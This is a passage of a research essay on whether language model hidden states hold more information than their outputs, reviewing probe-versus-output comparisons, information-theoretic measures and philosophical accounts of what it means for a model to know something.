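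I ≥ log₂ K − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. With about 50 candidates, the model's accuracy of 25.5 per cent corresponds to at least 0.64 bits, and a probe's accuracy of 73.9 per cent to 3.35 bits. But the probe's figure comes only from questions the model got wrong, so the paper treats it as a rough guide and not as a bound. The model's figure also ignores its answer probabilities.

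Recognising an answer is easier than producing one, so supplying candidate answers makes the task easier. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per question and added the recorded correct answer if it was missing, which happened for 64 per cent of questions. Their probe then had to pick out an answer that the model might never write. They scored the same candidates with the model's output probabilities, which is a much fairer comparison than setting the probe against the model's free answers. Their measure ranks answers within each question, so a misplaced threshold doesn't affect it.

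The probe learned from labelled answers, while the three output scores had no training. The paper's definition of hidden knowledge also requires the probe to beat every possible function of the outputs, but the experiments covered only three. A classifier trained on all three scores together would be a stronger test. Researchers can also report results with and without the added answers.

It is also unfair to compare a probe's yes/no judgement of a statement with the model's answer to an open question, because only the statement contains a proposed answer. Both measurements should come from the same prompt and the same run of the model. Even then, the format of the reply affects the score. Qwen3-8B was right on 94 per cent of the logic questions when the software compared only its scores for YES and NO, but on 85 per cent when it replied freely, because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained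 neither word. Counting those replies as wrong mixes a failure to follow instructions with a failure to express the answer. An experimenter can instead treat "neither" as a third possible output and let the predictor learn what it indicates.

Finally, a probe may have dozens of layers to choose from, each with thousands of coordinates, while the margin is a single number. If the experimenter picks the best layer on the test questions, some of the probe's advantage will be due to chance. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* chose the layer using only training questions and tested the probe on unseen logical structures. The output should also be given a flexible predictor. A curve or a set of bins fitted to one margin needs few labels, and it would recover the full 0.28 bits in the example where logistic regression found 0.17. Without it, conditional V-information would count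 some information already in the output as extra information in the hidden state.

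## What has been measured: how much hidden states add to outputs

Published estimates of what hidden states add to a model's outputs range from almost nothing to a large fraction of what the outputs already show. The studies below report accuracies and ranking scores rather than bits or codelengths, so none of them directly estimates unexpressed information. Two studies mentioned earlier used units of information, but Ravulapalli and Chadha had too few training examples for reliable cross-entropies, and *Attention Deficits in Language Models* calculated the probe's figure only on questions the model got wrong.

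### A threshold in the wrong place

The most tightly controlled comparison comes from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, which uses 30 patterns of logical argument, each written out in 20 subject areas. The model reads the premises and answers YES or NO to whether a proposed conclusion follows. Each of the 600 valid conclusions has an invalid partner that differs by one change of meaning, usually a positive statement turned negative or the reverse. The researchers held out each pattern in turn, training the probes on the other 29 and testing them on the one held out.

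They scored both the probe and the logit margin by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. Adding the same number to every margin doesn't change the AUC, so a badly placed threshold doesn't lower the output's score. The table shows three sizes of Qwen3, with the probe's lead calculated before rounding.

| Size | Free reply | Forced choice | Fitted threshold | Margin, AUC | Probe, AUC | Probe's lead |
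|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 92.3% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 94.3% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

The smallest model answered YES every time, yet the AUC of its margin was 83 per cent of the way from guessing to the probe's AUC. Its average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would switch to NO, so moving that point by an amount fitted on the other argument patterns removed most of the model's errors.

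The threshold also accounts for much of the effect of wording on accuracy. The researchers varied the phrasing, the answer labels and the order of the options for five models from three families. Across the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy was lower the further the average margin was from the threshold, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The ranking of the conclusions by margin changed much less. Showing the smallest model four worked examples moved its average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of the threshold and raised accuracy to about 82 per cent, while the margin's AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893.

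The paper defines knowing and expressing through V-information, but AUC ignores how confident a predictor is. AUC also has little room to rise near 1, so the probe's lead over the larger models looks smaller than it would in bits. The reported accuracies allow a rough conversion. If a predictor makes mistakes equally often on valid and invalid conclusions, each yes/no verdict provides 1 − h(e) bits, where e is its error rate. For the smallest model, the margin with a fitted threshold provides 0.30 bits and the probe, which was right 89.8 per cent of the time, provides 0.52. For the 4-billion model, the margin provides 0.62 bits and the probe, which was right 95.0 per cent of the time, provides 0.71. The probe's lead over the 4-billion model is therefore about 40 per cent of its lead over the smallest model when measured in bits, compared with about an eighth when measured by AUC.

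This conversion discards the confidence of both predictors, and the difference still comes from subtracting one predictor's score from the other's. Conditional V-information would require a third predictor that takes both the margin and the hidden state as input.

The paper also reports that the probe was right on 63.4 per cent (about 52) of the 82 questions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong. But the probe's overall accuracy implies that it got about 30 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly, so replacing the model's answers with the probe's would give a net gain of about 22 correct answers.

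### What the probe was reading

A conclusion can sound wrong even to someone who hasn't seen the premises. To measure this effect, the researchers removed the premises from the smallest model's input and trained a new probe on the resulting hidden states. Its AUC was 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the probe with the premises. On invalid conclusions made by negating a sentence, the probe without premises reached 0.933. On those made by swapping who did what to whom, it reached only 0.592, while the probe with the premises reached 0.915. The hidden states therefore contain the result of checking the conclusion against the premises, but much of the overall score comes from how plausible the conclusion is. Plausibility may also explain some of the probe's lead over the margin.

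A second task removes this clue. The model reads a list of moves by an ant on a grid ("move 3 units left", for example) and a proposed final position. Every false position is the true endpoint of some other path, so the position alone doesn't show whether it is correct, and a probe given only the position had an AUC of 0.500. The 0.6-billion-parameter model again answered YES every time.

| Length of path | Margin, AUC | Probe, AUC |
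|---|---|---|
| 2–3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| 4–6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |

Both predictors found little on the longer paths, which suggests that the method doesn't automatically produce a large gap. On the shorter paths, the probe's lead over the margin was 0.118, the largest in the study. The margin ranks those answers so poorly that a new threshold can't recover much, so this result is better evidence than the logic test that information is missing from the output. The 0.118 result falls outside the range in the paper's summary, which lists the information missed by the margin as 0.008 to 0.076.

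However, the margin uses only two of the model's scores. The missing information could be in the other tokens' scores, where the paper's comparison wouldn't detect it.

### When models write their own conclusions

The results were very different when the models wrote conclusions instead of judging them. Two other language models graded the conclusions, and the researchers tried to predict the grades with probes on the hidden states and, separately, with a classifier that used ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier had an AUC of 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probes. Combining the two did not improve the predictions.

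This was because these models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot. The hidden states may still have contained information about whether the logic was sound, but this experiment couldn't separate that from the visible signs of failure.

The grading method also affected how the probes compared with the ten features. An earlier version of the test counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the right one. This rule marked 15.7 per cent of the answers correct, while the strict graders accepted only 5.5 per cent. With the keyword labels, the probes appeared almost as good as the features (0.856 against 0.870), including on argument patterns they had not trained on. They had learned to predict keyword overlap, which depends partly on an answer's wording.

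Other studies of written answers also give reason for caution. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio et al., 2025) only partly confirmed earlier findings about truth probes in two open models, and found them difficult to extend to text generated by language models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether hidden states predict an answer's correctness better than features of the prompt, including the question's category. Hidden states were 2.4 points more accurate across all questions but 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure ones. Both differences are within the variation between test sets.

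That paper offers a plausible explanation. A model's own computation determines whether it will refuse to answer, so its hidden states must contain that decision. But the model may not represent whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the world.

### Ranking answers to factual questions

Gekhman and colleagues found much larger gaps in factual recall. Their roughly 1,700 test questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. For each question q, they measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method S puts a correct answer a above an incorrect answer b:

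K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of all pairs).

A linear probe on the hidden states had a higher average K than any of three output scores in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40 per cent higher than that of the best output score. In the Volvo bus example, eight correctly ranked pairs is 60 per cent more than five. In the same relative terms, the probe's lead in the logic test was only 9 per cent for the smallest model and 1 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model.

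A misplaced threshold can't explain the larger gap, because K depends only on how the answers to each question are ranked. K also prevents a probe from scoring well just by recognising easy questions, but it doesn't measure confidence. A probe that gives a correct answer a probability of 0.51 and an incorrect one 0.49 gets the same credit as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01, although the two probes' cross-entropies are very different.

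The task may account for part of the difference. In the logic test, the premises contain everything needed to judge the conclusion. In factual recall, the model has to retrieve the answer from its weights, and seeing the right answer may help it do so. The output score most like seeing the answer is the probability of "True" when the model is asked whether a proposed answer is correct. This score beat the other two output scores in every combination, so the models could recognise answers they were unlikely to write.

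Gekhman and colleagues also trained their probe, using about 2,000 other questions of the same four types, mostly ones the model could answer, but did not train the output scores. In the logic test, the margin was also untrained, yet the probe did only slightly better, so training only the probe doesn't guarantee a large gap. But the output scores for factual answers may have correctable faults that the margin lacks, such as a preference for short answers.

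Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to choose one of the 1,000 sampled answers to each question, but the practical benefit was much smaller than 40 per cent.

| Method of choosing the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 21.2% |
| Most probable whole answer among the samples | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score among the samples | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
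| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe chose a correct answer only 1.4 percentage points more often than the model's own probabilities did. It ranked many pairs of answers better without putting a correct answer first, and for many questions none of the sampled answers was correct.

For 7.2 per cent of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one. The probe's training examples were the model's own answers, so it could not have learned the style of the answers that the researchers added. These cases are good evidence that the hidden states contained usable information about answers the model almost never writes. They don't show that the output scores lacked this information, since the probability of "True" may have ranked some of the same answers first.

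### Stronger output baselines

Armstrong and colleagues compared their direction with only one output score, the average log-probability of an answer's tokens given the question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this score gave 41.0 per cent accuracy for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, while the direction taken from the model's hidden states gave 61.1 per cent. But the score also depends on how common the answer's words are and how many other ways there are to say the same thing. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, the probability of "True" always ranked answers better than this kind of score, so a stronger output baseline might have narrowed the gap.

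The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A direction fitted on other TruthfulQA questions improved accuracy by 38 to 52 points, but one fitted on the science questions improved it by only 5 to 13. The direction fitted on the fifty labelled questions may reflect what true answers in this collection tend to look like, for example that they are more cautious. A classifier trained on the text of the same answers would test this.

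Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, came closest to measuring conditional V-information. They built the strongest output baseline they could, then measured how much hidden states improved it. The baseline combined five kinds of data:

- the answer itself
- surface features such as length
- the text of the answer
- token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples
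- the text of the prompt

They trained a logistic regression on each kind to predict whether the model's response was wrong, and another to combine the five scores. To add the hidden state, they trained one more regression on it and included its score in the combination. In one task, the models had to give the catalogue number of a software weakness or a hacking technique, and a response counted as wrong if the number didn't exist. The other task was a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity.

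| Model and task | Outputs, AUC | Hidden state, AUC | Both, AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, catalogue numbers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, catalogue numbers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero. In every row, the gain is larger than the hidden state's AUC minus the outputs' AUC, which is −0.0451 for Qwen's catalogue numbers.

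The small gains on catalogue numbers are less informative about the models than the multiple-choice results, because the baseline may have acquired knowledge that the models lacked. The same number could appear in both the training and the test responses, so a classifier that saw only the numbers could learn from the labels which ones exist. For Qwen, this classifier had an AUC of 0.9826.

The design may also underestimate what the hidden states add. The hidden state enters the combination as a single, separately trained score, so the predictor can't use information that is useful only together with the answer. For example, it could miss a coordinate that indicates a mistake when the model leans towards option A but a correct answer when it leans towards option B. The gain also depended on the probe. For Qwen's multiple-choice answers, replacing the logistic regression with an MLP cut the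 gain from 0.0289 to 0.0045, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Properties other than correctness

In experiments on images, Fedzechkina and colleagues tested how much information unrelated to the question remains in a model's output scores. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether a photograph contained some object, such as a bicycle, and trained a linear probe to predict whether it also contained a person. They did not study whether a model knows the right answer.

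| Data available to the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Two highest scores | 50% |
| About 70 highest scores | 73% |
| About 470 highest scores | 92% |
| Best hidden layer | 94% |

The results were similar for two other models. The outputs retained less information about some details. In computer-generated scenes, the material of the background objects could be predicted with 67 per cent accuracy from Qwen's best hidden layer, but with only 51 per cent accuracy from more than 500 output scores, which is close to guessing.

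These figures are accuracies of separately trained probes, so they don't show how much the hidden state would add to the scores. Training a probe on several hundred scores also takes many labels. Performance on two of the attributes began to level off after about 5,000 queries, although 100 were enough to beat guessing.

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with the models' written classifications, the weakest kind of output baseline. The task was to classify a user's request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something, such as a booking. The probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the models' prompt contained a description of the categories and four examples. The table shows how often all three labels were right on 920 new requests.

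| Model | Written answer | Best text classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0% | 86.0% | 94.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59.7% | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.5% | 86.0% | 94.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.4% | 86.0% | 92.5% |

The text classifier counts short sequences of words and characters, and does not use the language model's hidden states. Trained on the same labels as the probes, it closed 65 to 83 per cent of the gap between the written answers and the probes. Learning the researchers' categories can therefore explain most of the gap. Some of these categories follow conventions that would have to be explicitly given to a model. For instance, "Find a hotel" counts as a request that changes nothing, even if the user intends to book.

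The remaining 6 to 9 points might come from what the models computed. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes were right 58 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the best text classifier. But Choo and colleagues didn't train a predictor on the models' output scores, so they can't tell whether those scores contained the same information.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model trained on a language model's hidden states and a few dozen examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's text output did, especially the less common statistics. The linear model could also beat the text by learning from other variables, without any labelled values of the target statistic. This makes it less likely that the advantage came from learning the target's typical values, but the linear model still had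 training that the text output lacked. The pattern held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

### Differences between models and differences between measures

The clearest evidence that models themselves differ comes from testing different models with nearly the same method. In the logic test, the 95 per cent interval for the probe's lead was 0.057 to 0.096 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.001 to 0.019 for the 4-billion-parameter one. The intervals don't overlap, so the smaller model probably leaves more out of its margin. The method differed slightly because the probe used the hidden state at the answer token for the smallest model and at the last input token for the larger ones.

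In factual recall, the relative gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. Llama's gap was small largely because the probability it assigned to "True" ranked answers well. Its gap was considerably larger when measured against the probability of writing each answer. Part of the difference between the two models' gaps therefore comes from how well each model judges a proposed answer when asked.

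Other disagreements disappear or shrink when only the output baseline changes. In the multiple-choice test, Li and colleagues first gave Llama's baseline the text of the option Llama chose. When they used Llama's full reply instead, the gain from the hidden state fell from 0.0596 to 0.0377, with the same model, hidden states and questions. Qwen usually replied with just a letter, so using its full replies added little text and hardly changed its gain. Comparing the two models using only the chosen option would have exaggerated the difference between them.

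The disagreement between the logic test and factual recall is harder to attribute to one cause, because the tasks, models and output scores all differ. Training a predictor on the output scores and answer texts from the factual questions would help. If it ranked the answers as well as the probe did, the 40 per cent gap would come mostly from using the output scores without training a predictor on them. If a large gap remained, these models' hidden states would contain much more usable information than their outputs for factual recall.

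Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The shrinking lead in the logic test can't be extrapolated to the strongest current models, because the 4-billion-parameter model was already close to the maximum AUC. Harder questions are needed to tell whether larger models' outputs reflect more of what their hidden states contain or whether those models had mastered this task.

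## Whether information that is easy to extract counts as knowledge

If a fair measurement finds a gap between hidden states and outputs, an observer can predict the right answers better with the hidden states than without them. Concluding that the model knows those answers requires a further argument. Hewitt offered one in a 2021 blog post explaining conditional probing, where he proposed that a system "knows exactly what it makes easier to predict". If that is right, V-information and codelength measure knowledge, as long as we compare the hidden states with what the same observer could get from the input.

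### Two primes and three boxes

One of Hewitt's two arguments comes from philosophy of mathematics. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, asked what it means to know a prime number. The largest known prime at the time was p = 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. Let p′ be the first prime larger than p. This description also specifies exactly one prime, and a computer could eventually find it by testing one candidate after another, but nobody would accept p′ as the new largest known prime.

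Aaronson explains that the two descriptions leave different amounts of work to do. Writing out p takes a number of steps proportional to its length (in binary it is 43,112,609 ones in a row). For p′, nobody knows a comparably fast method that is guaranteed to work. Primes of this size are about 30 million apart on average, but no one has proved that the gap after p isn't vastly longer. Hewitt adds that even numbers don't raise this problem. If we know one, we also know the next, because finding it takes almost no work.

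The other argument is about three imaginary boxes that receive logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a list of conditions on n variables, and the question is whether any of the 2ⁿ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1 meets them all. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but most researchers believe finding one can take exponentially long.

- The gold box prints a solution if there is one, and otherwise a string of zeros and ones that doesn't work.
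- The unk box does the same, but prints "blep" and "fren" instead of digits. A coin flip during its construction decided which word means 1.
- The id box prints a serial number, different for every puzzle.

Hewitt thinks the gold box clearly knows something about the solutions and the id box doesn't. The unk box is much closer to the gold box, since anyone who works out its two-word code can read its answers. Hewitt thinks hidden states are often like the unk box's bleps and frens, because the network has already done most of the computation and the probe only translates the result.

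The formal measures match these verdicts. Suppose half the puzzles have solutions, and an observer can check a solution but can only guess whether one exists. For an observer who already has the puzzle, the gold box's output adds 1 bit of information about whether a solution exists. The unk box's output also adds 1 bit, because the observer can try both translations. The id box's output adds nothing. The observer needs the puzzle as well as the output because the boxes print something even when there is no solution. The measure is therefore conditional V-information, with the puzzle as the baseline.

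The choice of baseline matters more for real networks. Even ELMo's random layer made parts of speech easier to predict than the word vectors alone did, so Hewitt's thesis, taken literally, implies that an untrained layer knows some grammar. A defender could reply that a baseline containing the neighbouring words would have removed most of the advantage. That seems right, but it means a claim about what a model knows is incomplete unless it specifies both the observer and the baseline.

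### How cryptographers define knowing a secret

Cryptography has a similar definition for when someone must prove that they know a secret without revealing it. Under this definition, a machine knows the solution to a puzzle if an efficient program, called a knowledge extractor, can compute the solution by running the machine.

Cryptographers say a machine knows the solution to a puzzle if a second machine, called an extractor, can get the solution from it. They choose one extractor in advance, and it has to work for every puzzle and with every machine that can pass the test. If the definition only required that some other machine could print the solution, that machine might have the solution built in and no connection to the first.

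An unrestricted probe has the same flaw as the simpler definition, because its success may come from the probe rather than the model. Ordinary probes fall somewhere in between. Researchers train a new one for each model and property, using labels that the cryptographic extractor doesn't get. The extractor's output is also easy to check, but there is no quick general way to check whether a statement about the world is true, so probing experiments rely on held-out labels.

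### Information that the model never uses

A hidden state may contain information that the rest of the network does not use. BERT's own attention heads, for example, apparently ignore much of the syntax that a retrained head can extract. Hewitt replies that it is still worth knowing what is easy to extract, because people often adapt a network or build its hidden states into other systems, and information that the original model ignores may matter in those uses.

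*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) gives a reason to accept that knowledge can go unused. The post, part of a series seeking a physical definition of knowledge, considers defining knowledge by its effect on action. In one example, a computer-driven go-kart uses a camera to plan its turns. A second drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects course, but it stores everything its sensors record. The second go-kart has more mutual information with the track, although the first seems to know the track better.

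Flint's test replaces a right turn with a left turn at the last moment. The planner has already prepared for a right turn, so it does worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along. The recorder does equally well either way, which suggests that its stored data never guided its driving.

But Flint then describes a ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coastline. The ship sinks and nobody ever acts on the map, yet Flint finds it strange to deny that the map was knowledge. In a comment on Flint's post, Charlie Steiner suggests that people call the map knowledge because they expect maps to be legible to whoever finds them.

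If Steiner is right, Hewitt's reply succeeds for an outsider who wants to read a model's hidden states, since information the model doesn't use can be as valuable as the map. The reply works less well when we explain a model's behaviour by saying that it knows an answer, because information that has no effect on the behaviour can't explain it.

### Conditions for a representation

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that tie an internal state to behaviour. Together they are enough for the state to represent some feature, such as the language of a text:

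- **Information:** the state has mutual information with the feature.
- **Exploitability:** the system can use this information, so that its behaviour can depend on the state in a way that fits the state's content.
- **Behaviour:** using the information enables the system to behave robustly with respect to the feature, so that small changes in the circumstances make little difference.
- **Role:** the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

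A street map of Toronto meets these conditions for a driver who navigates by it, but not for a driver who could only use it to soak up a spill.

Yetman doesn't claim that every condition is necessary, and takes no position on whether a representation amounts to knowledge. Hewitt and Yetman can therefore both be right, since a model may make a property easy to predict without representing it in Yetman's sense.

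For language models, the information condition excludes very little, because even an untrained network's hidden states meet it. Nearly all exclusions come from the other three conditions.

A test of behaviour alone can't replace these measures either. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who reaches her children's school from a place she has never started from before. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every street, or made only right turns out of habit and been lucky. She could also have a perfect map and fail to arrive because of roadworks. Similarly, a model's wrong answer doesn't prove that the model had no representation of the right one.

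Yetman argues that a small probe's success is good evidence that information is exploitable, just as an adult can surely follow the clues in a scavenger hunt if a child can. But the adult can still learn, whereas a trained model's weights are fixed, so the model may be unable to use what a probe can read. Yetman's definition of exploitability is stricter than the analogy suggests. Testing for exploitability probably requires changing the hidden state and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match, which measuring V-information or codelength does not involve.

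### Whether ease of extraction predicts use

A model might usually use the information that can be extracted from it, even if it doesn't always. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tested whether codelength predicts which features a model relies on after fine-tuning.

The researchers wanted to explain a mistake made by a fine-tuned BERT model. It judged that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the sentences contain the same words. Yet probes could identify who did what to whom from BERT's hidden states with over 90 per cent accuracy. Word overlap was also an imperfect clue in the training data, where 10 per cent of the overlapping pairs were not implications.

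In experiments by Lovering and colleagues, a target feature always determined the correct label, and a spurious feature often appeared alongside it. Some training examples had the spurious feature without the target, which showed that the spurious feature was unreliable. The researchers varied the share of these counterexamples from 0 to 50 per cent. They also measured each feature's online codelength and divided the spurious feature's by the target's, so a high ratio means the target is relatively easy to extract.

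They began with a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, the two codelengths were similar (0.36 kilobits for the spurious feature and 0.29 for the target), and the network stopped relying on the 2 when as few as 0.1 per cent of its training examples were counterexamples. When the target was that the first and last numbers matched, the target's codelength was about 398 kilobits, and the network kept making mistakes even with a large share of counterexamples.

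The main experiments used 20 pairs of features in English sentences, which the models had to classify as grammatical or not. In one pair, the target feature was that the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was that the noun just before the verb was singular. For each pair, the researchers found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the models performed almost perfectly. The table shows the rank correlation between this share and the codelength ratio.

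| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. BERT and T5 learned every target feature to over 99 per cent accuracy when it was the only one available, so their failures didn't come from an inability to detect it. They could still fail to use it when an easier feature was also present.

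This is good evidence that codelength is related to what a model will learn to use, which supports Hewitt's point about adapted models. It is weaker evidence about hidden states, because Lovering and colleagues calculated codelengths by training all of the model's weights, not just a probe on frozen hidden states. They therefore used how quickly a model learns each feature alone to predict which one it relies on when it learns from both. They say they haven't shown that ease of extraction causes use, and suggest testing this by making a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning.

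Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-2 with rewards instead of labels. The model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone if the target feature was present and in a negative tone otherwise. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating. When the two features always appeared together in training, models whose target feature was easier to extract earned more reward on test prompts that contained only one of the features.

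Targets that were harder to extract also required more counterexamples. In three of the tasks, ordered from the easiest target to the hardest, the share of counterexamples needed for high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature was 1, 5 and 50 per cent. But results for prompts with only the target feature were mixed. Cruz and colleagues also excluded training runs that did not reach high reward on prompts with neither feature, and warn that larger models with many competing features may behave in more complicated ways.

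Research on social bias also provides some evidence. *MultiContrievers* (2024) cites a 2022 finding that the easier it is to extract gender from a language model, the more gender bias the model shows when it classifies biographies or identifies whom a pronoun refers to.

However, *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that methods for making models less biased can make the bias easier to extract. It used codelength to study two misleading clues, word overlap and negation. A short codelength in a finished model is therefore an unreliable guide to what that model is using. This is consistent with the result from Lovering and colleagues, who measured features before fine-tuning to predict what would happen afterwards.

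### Better extraction methods

If knowledge is whatever we can easily extract, a model seems to learn something new whenever researchers invent a better probe, although nothing in the model has changed. Hewitt gives two possible replies. We could accept that what a network knows depends partly on us. Or we could say that the better probe was always possible, so the network always had the knowledge, and our measurements only give a lower bound on what it knows.

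The same issue arises with prime numbers. Cramér's conjecture implies that the gap after a prime with n digits is never much more than n². If someone proved it, we could be sure that a simple search would find the next prime, p′, in a reasonable number of steps, and Aaronson notes that p′ would then count as known. The proof would give us this guarantee without changing the number or the search.

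A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another famous conjecture about primes, isn't enough, because the limit mathematicians can derive from it, about n · 2^(n/2), still grows exponentially with the number of digits. The mathematician Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude found a proof in November 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

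The lower-bound reply works only if we choose the predictive family V first, a restriction Hewitt doesn't state there. If every possible method counts, the best lower bound rises to the mutual information, and a random network counts as knowing as much as a trained one. Once V is fixed, a better training procedure or more labels can improve our estimate of a fixed quantity. Moving from linear probes to large networks changes the quantity, so a higher score afterward doesn't show that the earlier estimate was too low.

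### Whether a book knows things

A geography textbook makes it much easier to predict which city is a country's capital, so by Hewitt's thesis the book knows the capitals. Hewitt accepts this, and says one could say the same of a search system. The thesis isn't about agents, and "contains knowledge" would do just as well as "knows".

This answer is consistent, but it gives up much of what interests people in the claim that a model knows more than its outputs show. The claim suggests that the model may be withholding something, which nobody suspects of a closed book. Yetman's conditions, unlike Hewitt's account, rule out books, because a book has no behaviour of its own that its text could guide.

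A model also differs from a book if it can answer questions whose answers it never stored. Aaronson discusses an imaginary table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation up to some length. Such a table could imitate a person, but its size would grow exponentially with the length of the conversation and soon be too large for the observable universe. A system that does the same job at a realistic size must use a method that needs less storage than looking up replies.

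Yetman describes an experiment with Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers removed a quarter of the tree of possible games from its training data and tested it on games from the whole tree. It still chose legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time, so it can't have been relying only on memorised games.

V-information doesn't capture this difference unless the test examples require the model to work out an answer rather than recall it. In the logic test, the model had to work out whether each conclusion followed. A question such as who manufactures a particular bus usually leaves nothing to work out, because the model either learned the fact in training or didn't. The largest measured gaps between hidden states and outputs come from questions of this kind, where the model most resembles a book. But a person who has memorised a list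 of capitals resembles a book in the same way, and we readily say that the person knows them.

### What the labels can't separate

A probe learns whatever predicts its labels. Suppose an experimenter labels 1,000 statements as true or false and gets every one right. "The statement is true" and "the experimenter believes the statement" then have the same value for all 1,000. The two targets have the same V-information and the same codelength, whichever probe the experimenter uses, because the formulas contain only the hidden states and the labels. Adding more statements that the experimenter labels correctly wouldn't distinguish the two targets.

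Yetman discusses experiments by Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), who trained probes on six sets of true and false statements, using hidden states from a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The probes were right between 72 and 97 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some other feature that correlates with truth in simple statements.

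Yetman replies that if the other feature is correlated with truth, such a probe still shows that the hidden state carries information about truth, though indirectly. Similarly, neurons in the first visual area of the brain respond to patterns of light on the retina, and the brain uses their responses as information about objects. This is a fair defence of the claim that the information is present, but it doesn't justify calling the probe a truth detector, because the correlation can fail, as it did with negation.

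A probe's score against the true labels also fails to distinguish a false belief from no belief. Suppose a model treats "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true throughout its computation. A probe that reads the model's view perfectly will call the statement true and lose bits for it. A probe would also lose bits if the hidden state contained no usable information about the statement. Harding's 2023 account of representation requires that a state be able to misrepresent a feature. Yetman drops this requirement, partly because an inaccurate map can still be useful to a driver who stays on the roads it shows correctly. But anyone who wants to know what a model believes needs to know whether it has a false belief or none.

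The remedy is to test the probe on statements that the candidate targets would label differently. An experimenter could train a probe on statements that are both true and widely believed, along with others that are neither, and then test it on common misconceptions. If it labels the misconceptions false, it isn't just tracking popular belief, although it might be tracking the views of experts. To rule that out, the experimenter would need statements that experts get wrong, and another source for the right answers. For questions that nobody can yet answer, there are no labels to test the probe against.
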